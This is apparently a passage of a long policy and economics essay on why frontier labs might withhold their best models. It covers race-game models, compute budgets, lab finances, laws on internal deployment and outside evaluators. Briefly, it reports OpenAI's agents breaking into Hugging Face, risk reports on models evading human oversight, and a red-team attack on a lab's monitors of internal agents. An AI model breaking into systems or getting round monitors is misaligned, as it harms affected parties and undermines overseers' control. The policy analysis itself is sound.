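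Anthropic changed its policy more. Its old rules committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic applies the least-restrictive-lab argument to safety, warning that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

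An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out when the company will still delay developing and releasing models that pass its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

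Anthropic therefore promises to wait when it is clearly ahead or when everyone is being careful, the same two situations in which withholding would lengthen the open-weight lag. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic makes no firm promise, though it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. Neither company's policy requires it to release anything, but under both, a rival's progress or release can remove a reason to wait.

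### Why didn't rivals force Mythos Preview out?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public even though its rivals were close and, in the simple game, it should have sold the model. monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek released Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and V4 between 16 and 24 April 2026, while Mythos Preview stayed invitation-only.

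Opus 4.7 is probably the main reason Anthropic didn't have to release its stronger model. The game assumes that a lab's older model earns only 2 against a rival's new one. If Opus 4.7 could compete with GPT-5.5, it earned Anthropic something closer to 5, and Anthropic lost very little by withholding the stronger model. This would also explain how both companies could keep better models in-house that autumn.

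Mythos Preview was also dangerous to sell. If customers had used it to break into banks or hospitals, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, public anger and possibly new laws. In the game, withholding is the better choice, even against a rival that sells, if such risks lower the expected payoff from selling by more than 2. Anthropic also earned some money from its selected partners while it withheld the model, and it may not have had enough chips to serve everyone.

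Competition may also have led Anthropic to release after a delay. Fable 5, which gave the public most of the same abilities, came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5. Anthropic hasn't said whether GPT-5.5 affected the release date.

OpenAI also slowed down that summer. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might be a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

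So a lab with close rivals can still delay a release, but OpenAI's delay was short. It restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra six days later, 33 days after announcing the model's mathematical results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills at first. Anthropic had handled Fable 5 in much the same way. The two-lab game doesn't include the option of selling access to most of a model's capabilities and withholding the rest, which keeps most customers while still denying followers the withheld part.

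### What would weaken the pressure?

Competitive pressure to release would weaken most directly if one lab's lead over the others widened. Buck thinks release delays could grow again if one company's AI speeds up the company's research enough to put it solidly ahead. That company would risk less by withholding a model, because nobody else could sell an equal one.

Labs may also start to compete on research speed more than on sales. In 12 of the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), researchers gave competitive advantage as a reason to keep models that can do AI research in-house. In 10, they gave financial pressure as a reason to release them, and some added that no lab could afford to withhold a model while its competitors sold theirs.

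The balance between these two motives depends on what a lab expects to win. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can disclose or conceal breakthroughs they make on the way to a final invention. In the model, very large rewards for finishing first discourage disclosure. If labs come to believe that the first to automate AI research will take most of the market, this year's sales will matter less to them.

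Research seems to be becoming a bigger use of labs' models. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). That figure counts effort, not results, so it doesn't mean research went four times as fast.

Governments can stop labs from releasing models whether or not the labs compete. When the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June, customers and developers trying to catch up could still use other labs' models. A limit on releases by all American labs would make them hold back together without having to trust one another, and Chinese open-weight developers would then have no new American models to learn from. In seven of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers suggested that a government might instead stop labs from keeping models to themselves, and one predicted an FBI raid.

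### Could the labs hold back together?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Hassabis, Altman and Musk voiced support after Amodei called for slower development in September (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

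If the leading labs agree not to sell their new models but keep developing at full speed, the open-weight lag grows, whereas if they agree to slow development and followers don't slow down too, it shrinks. An agreement not to sell is also easier to check, because everyone can see when a lab starts selling a model, while a lab can secretly break a promise to slow down for as long as it keeps the new model in-house.

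Two economic models show how much this secrecy matters. The earlier one, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two firms that improve a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Each advance of the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Roughly, a firm wants to continue while the percentage gain in profit from doing so exceeds the risk of disaster.

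In one of their examples, both firms stop by the time the technology reaches this level:

**limit = (1/κ) · ln( (β + γ/2) / λ₀ )**

Here β is how fast a firm's own progress increases the prize, γ is how strongly its market share depends on being ahead, λ₀ is the initial risk, and κ is how fast the risk grows. With β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the limit is about 1.0 if market share doesn't depend on being ahead (γ = 0) and about 3.5 if γ = 1, so competition for customers can take the firms more than three times as far into danger.

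That result assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms take too long to find out, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm wants to change alone) in which both race until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, they may race forever or stop immediately.

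More transparency doesn't always help. If labs learn sooner that a rival has stopped, it is safer to stop first, but a lab also loses less by continuing until the rival stops. At intermediate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only much faster detection restores it. In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes that AI companies would need ways to verify one another's claims, as in nuclear arms control. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has called for such a slowdown.

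*Cooperating against Catastrophe* deals directly with the gap between internal and public models. Firms can now speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of their top speed. The firms can agree to go no faster than safety research. If each sees the other's models only after a delay of L, a firm that cheats can build up this lead before its rival reacts:

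**hidden lead = L · (1 − g)**

If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and models stay in-house for six months, the cheat gains three months.

Whether the agreement holds depends on this delay and on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. The figures here use one set of Fudenberg and Koh's values, with g at one half, and assume that the danger is constant once firms are ahead of safety research. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms race however short the delay. If it is 1 or more, they can keep to the safe pace however long the delay. In between, they can cooperate only if the delay is short enough. The longest delay that works rises from 0.09 units of time at a rate of 0.6 to 0.61 at a rate of 0.9, so the firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. The units are abstract and can't be converted into months for real labs.

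If this is right, keeping models in-house for longer makes it harder for labs to agree to slow down. They would be more likely to keep racing in private, and open-weight models would fall further behind.

Both models have only two firms, but a real agreement would need to include at least five American labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. An agreement to withhold models is also harder to maintain with more labs, because followers can learn from a model if even one lab near the frontier sells it.

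## When does keeping a model in-house pay better than selling it?

A lab gives up income when it withholds its best model, even if it has no close rival. Whether withholding the model is worth the lost income depends on what else the lab could do with the chips and staff that a release would require, and on how much it values a longer lead.

### One lab's budget

Anthropic holds daily meetings to divide its computing power between developing models, internal use and customers, according to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast interview with the company's finance chief. Suppose customers would pay p for an hour on one of a lab's chips. If the lab used the hour for research instead, it would make g months of extra progress (a tiny fraction of a month), and it values each month of progress at V. Research is the better use of the hour if:

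**g · V > p**

The condition leaves out the chip's rent because the lab pays it either way. As a lab moves more hours to research, g falls because the lab runs its most promising experiments first, and p rises because it turns away its lowest-paying customers first. Most labs therefore split their hours between research and customers. A lab with idle chips loses nothing by using them for research, but few labs have any. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that computing power still fell short of demand despite record spending.

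This condition divides up the chips but doesn't settle which model customers get, since a lab could keep selling its older models on the same number of chips. Withholding the newest model for a while pays if:

**V · (months of progress gained) > income lost + later losses**

The later losses from keeping a model in-house include customers who don't come back and lessons the lab would have learned from users. If withholding the model also slows followers, the lab can add the value of that delay to the gains from keeping it in-house.

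### What the labs earn and where their chips go

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, more than 11 times as much as a year earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). It had an operating loss of a little over half a billion dollars. Without share-based pay and charitable contributions, it would have made a profit of $2.5 billion.

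OpenAI loses far more. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to its reported accounts, as summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The third-quarter figures in the table are from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
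| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Result with the same costs and no sales | $14.5 billion loss | $20.9 billion loss |
| Share of computing that serves customers | Under a third (first half of 2026) | About half (2025) |

Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's were running at over $40 billion in August, and Fortune put them at about $50 billion at the end of November. The real difference is smaller because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't.

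The figures in the last row come from different kinds of evidence. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's share from the company's IPO filing. OpenAI's share is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The two companies seem to be moving in opposite directions. Serving customers took about 40% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, and about 30% of OpenAI's in 2024.

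In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and took in $16.3 billion. If less than a third of the computing served customers, each dollar spent serving them brought in more than $5 on average. Anthropic still used most of its chips for research. One reason is that this year's research produces the models it will sell next year, so research can be the better use of chips even if the lab ignores the possibility of a takeoff. Another reason may be that the last customers a lab serves pay much less than the average.

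Rao seems to have said that Anthropic deliberately gives up sales for research. In Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview from May, he says the company reserves a minimum amount of computing for model development even when this makes it harder to serve customers. He also says that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more if its employees stopped using its models.

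The median OpenAI researcher used about $150 worth of coding agents a day in July and about $600 by late August, at the prices customers pay. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff got the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A strong internal model therefore increases a lab's own need for chips, and a lab that sells the model has to serve customers as well as its researchers.

### What would a month of progress have to be worth?

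Take a lab with sales of $80 billion a year that uses a third of its chips to serve customers and the rest for research. If the lab stopped selling anything, it would have 1.5 times as many chips for research. By Greenblatt's formula, with researchers working no faster than before, that gives:

**overall speed = ⅔ · 1.5^0.45 + ⅓ ≈ 1.13**

If the developer kept its model in-house for a year, it would make about 1.6 months of extra progress and lose $80 billion. Keeping the model in-house would therefore pay better than selling it only if each extra month of progress were worth more than $50 billion to the developer.

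The other rows of the table cover scenarios in which the lab keeps selling older models, loses a quarter of its sales and moves the chips that served those sales into research. In the third row, the work of releasing a model would also have slowed research by 5%. In the fourth, AI does all the research, so extra chips add researchers as well as experiments, and the exponent rises from 0.45 to 1.

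| What the lab does for a year | Income lost | Progress gained | Break-even value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells nothing | $80 billion | 1.60 months | $50 billion |
| Sells only older models | $20 billion | 0.44 months | $46 billion |
| The same, and saves release work | $20 billion | 1.06 months | $19 billion |
| The same, and AI does all the research | $20 billion | 1.65 months | $12 billion |

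The quarter and the 5% are invented, and the last row is generous because many copies of an AI researcher working in parallel are worth less than one that works faster. The example also leaves out larger training runs and any slowdown among followers, which would both favour withholding. Still, it suggests that freeing up chips is a weak reason to withhold a model today. Avoiding the work of release is a stronger reason, if that work slows research by anything like 5%.

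If being first to some decisive level of AI is worth $5 trillion to a lab, for example, and each extra month of lead raises its chance of getting there first by one percentage point, then a month of progress is worth $50 billion. An increase of about a quarter of a percentage point is enough to make a month worth $12 billion. Executives can reasonably disagree by a factor of ten about both the value of being first and how much a month of lead improves their chances, so it is hard to predict what they will do.

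### Patel's case that the balance will tip

In his essay of 2 December 2026, Patel argues that as AI takes over AI research, the leading lab will lose far more and gain less by releasing its best model. The faster research is going, the more progress a lab loses to preparing a release.

Patel also expects model releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI that can do some white-collar jobs from start to finish is probably only a year or two away. Each new model might then threaten another group of workers, and a lab might fear that the public or the government would turn against it. The lab could avoid some of this backlash by using its models only internally. He also thinks a lab would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access to its current models.

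Anthropic's S-1 gives some support to the last point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this puts a high value on a month of progress. But when it filed, Anthropic was selling access to models as fast as it could buy chips, so the belief alone doesn't lead a lab to stop selling.

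Avoiding release work is a weaker reason to keep a model in-house than it seems. The models that speed up research can also write interfaces, build tests and draft legal documents, so the burden on staff may shrink as the models improve. Patel also thinks a lab must solve most of the safety problems before it can trust a model to build its successor, so he wants labs to release models before using them that way. On this view, a careful lab would do most of the safety work even for a model it withheld, and would save less work by withholding it than a careless lab would.

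Fear of backlash could push a company either to keep a model in-house or to sell it. Patel acknowledges that the data don't yet show AI automating whole jobs. If that starts to happen, people may be at least as angry at a company they discover has been keeping a much stronger model to itself as at one that sells its best model.

### Bills, shareholders and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. In September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it takes in in a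 quarter.

Anthropic could still survive for a while without customers. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would cover its commitments for a little over two years if it had no other expenses, such as salaries. It could easily afford to pause sales for a few months, but stopping permanently would require investors to fund hundreds of billions of dollars of computing for a company whose models nobody could buy.

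Investors have already given AI labs a lot of money in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing, although the labs' plans cost far more than their current profits. But Anthropic's investors had seen its sales grow ninefold in a year. OpenAI has less room to withhold a model, because it already depends on outside money even while selling its best public models. Google and Meta could afford to withhold one for longer, since they can fund AI research from their advertising businesses.

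Anthropic's new shareholders can't easily force it to sell a particular model. The founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares, as Mowshowitz explains, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission. But shareholders can sell their shares, and a fall in the price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but Anthropic has already warned investors that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

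A lab whose models on sale look weaker than a rival's may still grow, but more slowly, at least for a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, though its sales still rose by more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions seasonal demand and customers' objections to how Anthropic stored data from Fable.

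A longer delay would cost a lab more because cheap rivals would catch up with the models it still sells. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. Customers now pay Anthropic more for the extra 20 points. If Anthropic sold nothing better than Opus 5.5 for a year, an open-weight model would probably match it well before the year ended, and Anthropic would have to cut its price or lose much of the business. A loss of a quarter of sales may be a fair guess for a delay of a few months but too low for a year.

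A lab that stops selling its model also learns less, because millions of customers try things its own staff would not think of and find failures that tests miss. Anthropic, for example, saw from its customers' behaviour that many were giving difficult work to a cheaper model because Opus seemed too expensive. It cut the price of Opus, and usage rose by more than enough to make up for the cut. Such lessons are valuable to a company that sells to lawyers and accountants, but less so to one that mainly wants its model to do AI research, because its own researchers use the model for that every day.

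### Selling part of the model, or selling it to fewer people

A shortage of chips is normally a reason to raise prices, not to withhold a model. If an hour of chip time is worth $20 to a lab for research, the lab can offer it to customers at $20 and use whatever they don't buy for research. Anthropic does something like this. A million tokens of output cost $10 from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1, according to Sacra, and partners paid $125 for Mythos Preview. But a high price may not deter a criminal, or a follower that values what it learns from the model more than the answers themselves.

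In *Cut Off*, Leicht (2026) expects labs and governments to ration access for both economic and security reasons. He argues that software companies can serve another customer for almost nothing, but each new user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips. Greater efficiency will make today's best model cheap next year, but not the best model available then. A lab can also hardly earn back its research costs if a follower copies the model through distillation within six months. Leicht also expects that once the US government helps decide who gets a model, it will use that power in trade disputes.

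He describes access widening in stages:

1. American security agencies get a new model.
2. Trusted companies use it to fix weaknesses.
3. Customers who pass strict identity checks get it.
4. Everyone else gets it a few months after development, mostly through limited products such as chatbots and coding agents.

Labs would offer unlimited API access only when the next generation was already in development. Leicht thinks this would be bad for growth and for countries outside the United States, and he proposes building more data centres and strengthening defences to avoid it.

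GPT-5.6 and Astra both went to selected organisations first, which partly supports Leicht's view. But the public got Astra within days, and Anthropic now sells Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, for less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Leicht's point about copying also supports selling quickly as much as selling slowly. If a model has only six months before cheap imitations arrive, its developer has good reason to sell as much as possible in that time.

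Selling a model only to selected customers would cost a lab less than one might expect. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over a year, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Anthropic could reserve its best model for large, vetted customers and still offer it to those who provide most of its revenue. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue comes from customers who break its rules, some of whom it would lose anyway by enforcing those rules. Large customers can't be fully separated from the public, though, because some of them build Claude into products that anyone can use.

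A lab can also sell a smaller model and keep the large one in-house. That frees chips and retains customers who mainly want something fast and cheap. Rao doubts how well this would work, saying that businesses gain a great deal from the best models and that even ordinary consumers switch as soon as a new Opus appears.

A lab reveals less of its model by selling finished products than by selling access. A company that buys a contract review sees comments on its contract, and a follower could learn much less from those than from unrestricted access to the model that wrote them. Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'* quotes a statement in which OpenAI expects licensing and payment by results to develop in fields such as drug discovery. A lab could then go further, using a model that it never offers to anyone and taking a share of any resulting drug's profits.

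Products like these put a lab in competition with its own customers. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Customers who pay by usage, many of them developers, provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic would be taking a risk if it drove them away before its own products could replace that revenue.

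### A lab with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence set out in 2024 to sell nothing until its single product was ready. With no customers to serve, it can use every chip it rents for research. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that its research budget was closer to those of bigger labs than people assumed, because those labs used so much of their computing to serve customers.

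That was a reasonable argument when the company had raised about $3 billion, but the other labs have grown much larger since. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If research still took two thirds of that, $3 billion would have paid for about six weeks of Anthropic's research computing. Anthropic could spend so much partly because it had customers and investors could see how quickly it was gaining more.

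Sutskever had also begun to doubt the plan. In the same interview, he said the company might release something earlier, either because superintelligence was taking too long or because people need to see powerful AI at work to understand it.

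## What could outsiders still see of a lab's progress?

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a lab's progress when it releases a model. If the lab kept its best model in-house, outsiders would depend on legally required reports, voluntary disclosures, and indirect signs such as accidents, leaks and spending. Most official reporting covers model safety, so it shows little about how far ahead a lab is.

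### What a release shows

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it published a 319-page safety document, and outsiders could check the company's claims against the model. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the model's safeguards. After any major release, research groups such as Epoch AI compare benchmark scores, government institutes test for dangerous skills, and millions of customers run into failures that the lab's tests missed. The price also gives some idea of what the model costs to run.

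None of this happens with a model that outsiders can't use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts AI with industries where regulators get involved earlier. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

A lab can still publish results for a model it hasn't released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving detailed benchmark scores and reporting a leap in hacking ability. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and it announced the model six weeks after its staff began using it widely.

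### Legal duties on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, deal with internal use more directly than other American laws. As of January 2026, their rules on it were nearly identical. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before making it available to a third party, but doesn't have to publish one for a model that stays in-house.

Large developers do have some duties for internal use. They must publish a general framework explaining how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary of them every quarter. When they report a serious incident, they must say whether it involved internal use.

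The European Union's AI Act is harder to interpret. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. But an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and putting a system into service can include using it in-house. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* defends this reading, under which the Act covers most models that a lab uses for real work in the EU. The exemption for scientific research shouldn't apply to a lab that uses a model to build its next product.

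The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires a detailed report on each model's capabilities and test results. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps*, companies must provide this report only when they place a model on the market, so for an internal model regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. But under the broader reading of the Act, internal use counts as placing a model on the market, so the detailed report should be due for internal models too, though nobody has tested this yet.

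| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No registration | Developer must register with the state | Developer must assess risks during development |
| Internal use | Quarterly risk summary | Quarterly risk summary | Safety framework; full model report disputed |
| Release | Report on the model | Report on the model | Full model report |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report, even if the model is never released |
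| Who learns about internal use | State officials | State officials | European regulators |
| What the public learns about internal use | The general framework | The general framework | At most a summary |

*Internal Deployment Gaps* identifies three weaknesses in these rules. One is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensive" use, so a lab could argue that a model its researchers use every day is still in development. California's quarterly duty also applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, would presumably be exempt however capable its models became. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would ban developers from deploying models without complying with it, but the ban would not affect models used only inside the company.

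The rules also suit products that don't change between inspections, while an internal model can change every day. A lab might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's code and connecting it to other tools. If the lab judges each change too small to matter, it has nothing new to disclose, even if the changes together make the model much more capable.

Regulators have no independent way to find out which internal models exist. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data and can't verify them. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. New York's register would help them identify companies, but it doesn't list models.

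Even a lab that complied fully with the state laws might not reveal a growing lead, because those laws cover catastrophic risk. It could truthfully tell California every quarter that the risk was low while its lead doubled.

Companies also decide how much to commit to in their frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

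The federal government gets early access to some models under the executive order of June 2026, but the scheme is voluntary, and the access period is counted back from the release date. A lab that never planned to release a model would have no date to count from. The public can't check how the scheme treats such a case, because the government has kept the details confidential. In September a group of AI policy advocates wrote to President Trump asking him to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

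### How good are Anthropic's risk reports?

Anthropic publishes some information that the state laws don't require. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one, "Model 2", that Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the public model Fable 5, so the capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models was apparently small in mid-July. Outsiders could learn this when the report came out, two to seven weeks later.

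METR has reviewed several of these reports and found weaknesses in their arguments. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the August report's argument that models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because its training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left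 out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its harsh wording suggests that METR didn't soften its judgment to get the review published.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up research, which matters more for the lead. In public, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative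 than "less than two". The numbers are close, but Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling, and a reader of the public version could easily have thought the company was further from it.

### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether each lab kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to starting at once.

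Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team of evaluators from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

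This arrangement produced METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny says they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

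METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, although they can't check the estimate.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has.

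Gyges wrote before METR's autumn reviews came out. METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public, for example by saying that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so the concern about independence now looks weaker. The concern about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end the arrangement just when it had the most to hide, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

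Other labs have given METR access for less ambitious work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study, covering one month, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Evaluators could compare the labs by repeating this study, whereas an evaluator at a single lab can estimate how fast that lab is progressing but not how far ahead it is.

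### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

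The Accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

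The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments requires a company to tell anyone how capable its unreleased models are. An auditor may find out while checking the controls, but could work for months without telling the public anything. Safe Superintelligence, the company most openly committed to keeping its models in-house, has not signed the commitments.

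### What labs could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of things labs should disclose about the models they use for important internal work. The proposal also covers publicly released models, because they can still do damage if they have access to a lab's training systems.

| Subject | Examples of what a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of AI research and coding; share of internal computing that runs internal models |
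| Use | Types of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitors; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

The first row would be the most useful for estimating a lead. If a lab reported the scores of its best internal and best public models together, outsiders could estimate the gap between them directly. The proposed benchmarks are RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but according to the proposal, the best models may soon get close to the maximum scores. Two models that score near 100% can still differ greatly on harder work, so labs would have to keep replacing the tests.

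Labs would report these scores whenever they made a major update to an internal model, and at least every 90 days. This would fix part of the problem with quarterly summaries, because a new model would trigger a report, but the lab would still decide which updates were major.

Outside checks would make the answers more credible, because they can find weaknesses that a lab might miss if it only listed its safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

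### Accidents, leaks and spending

Outsiders can sometimes infer a lab's progress from information the lab doesn't present as a sign of progress. Mathematical results from unreleased models have given some idea of what those models can do, but a lab trying to hide its lead could stop announcing such results.

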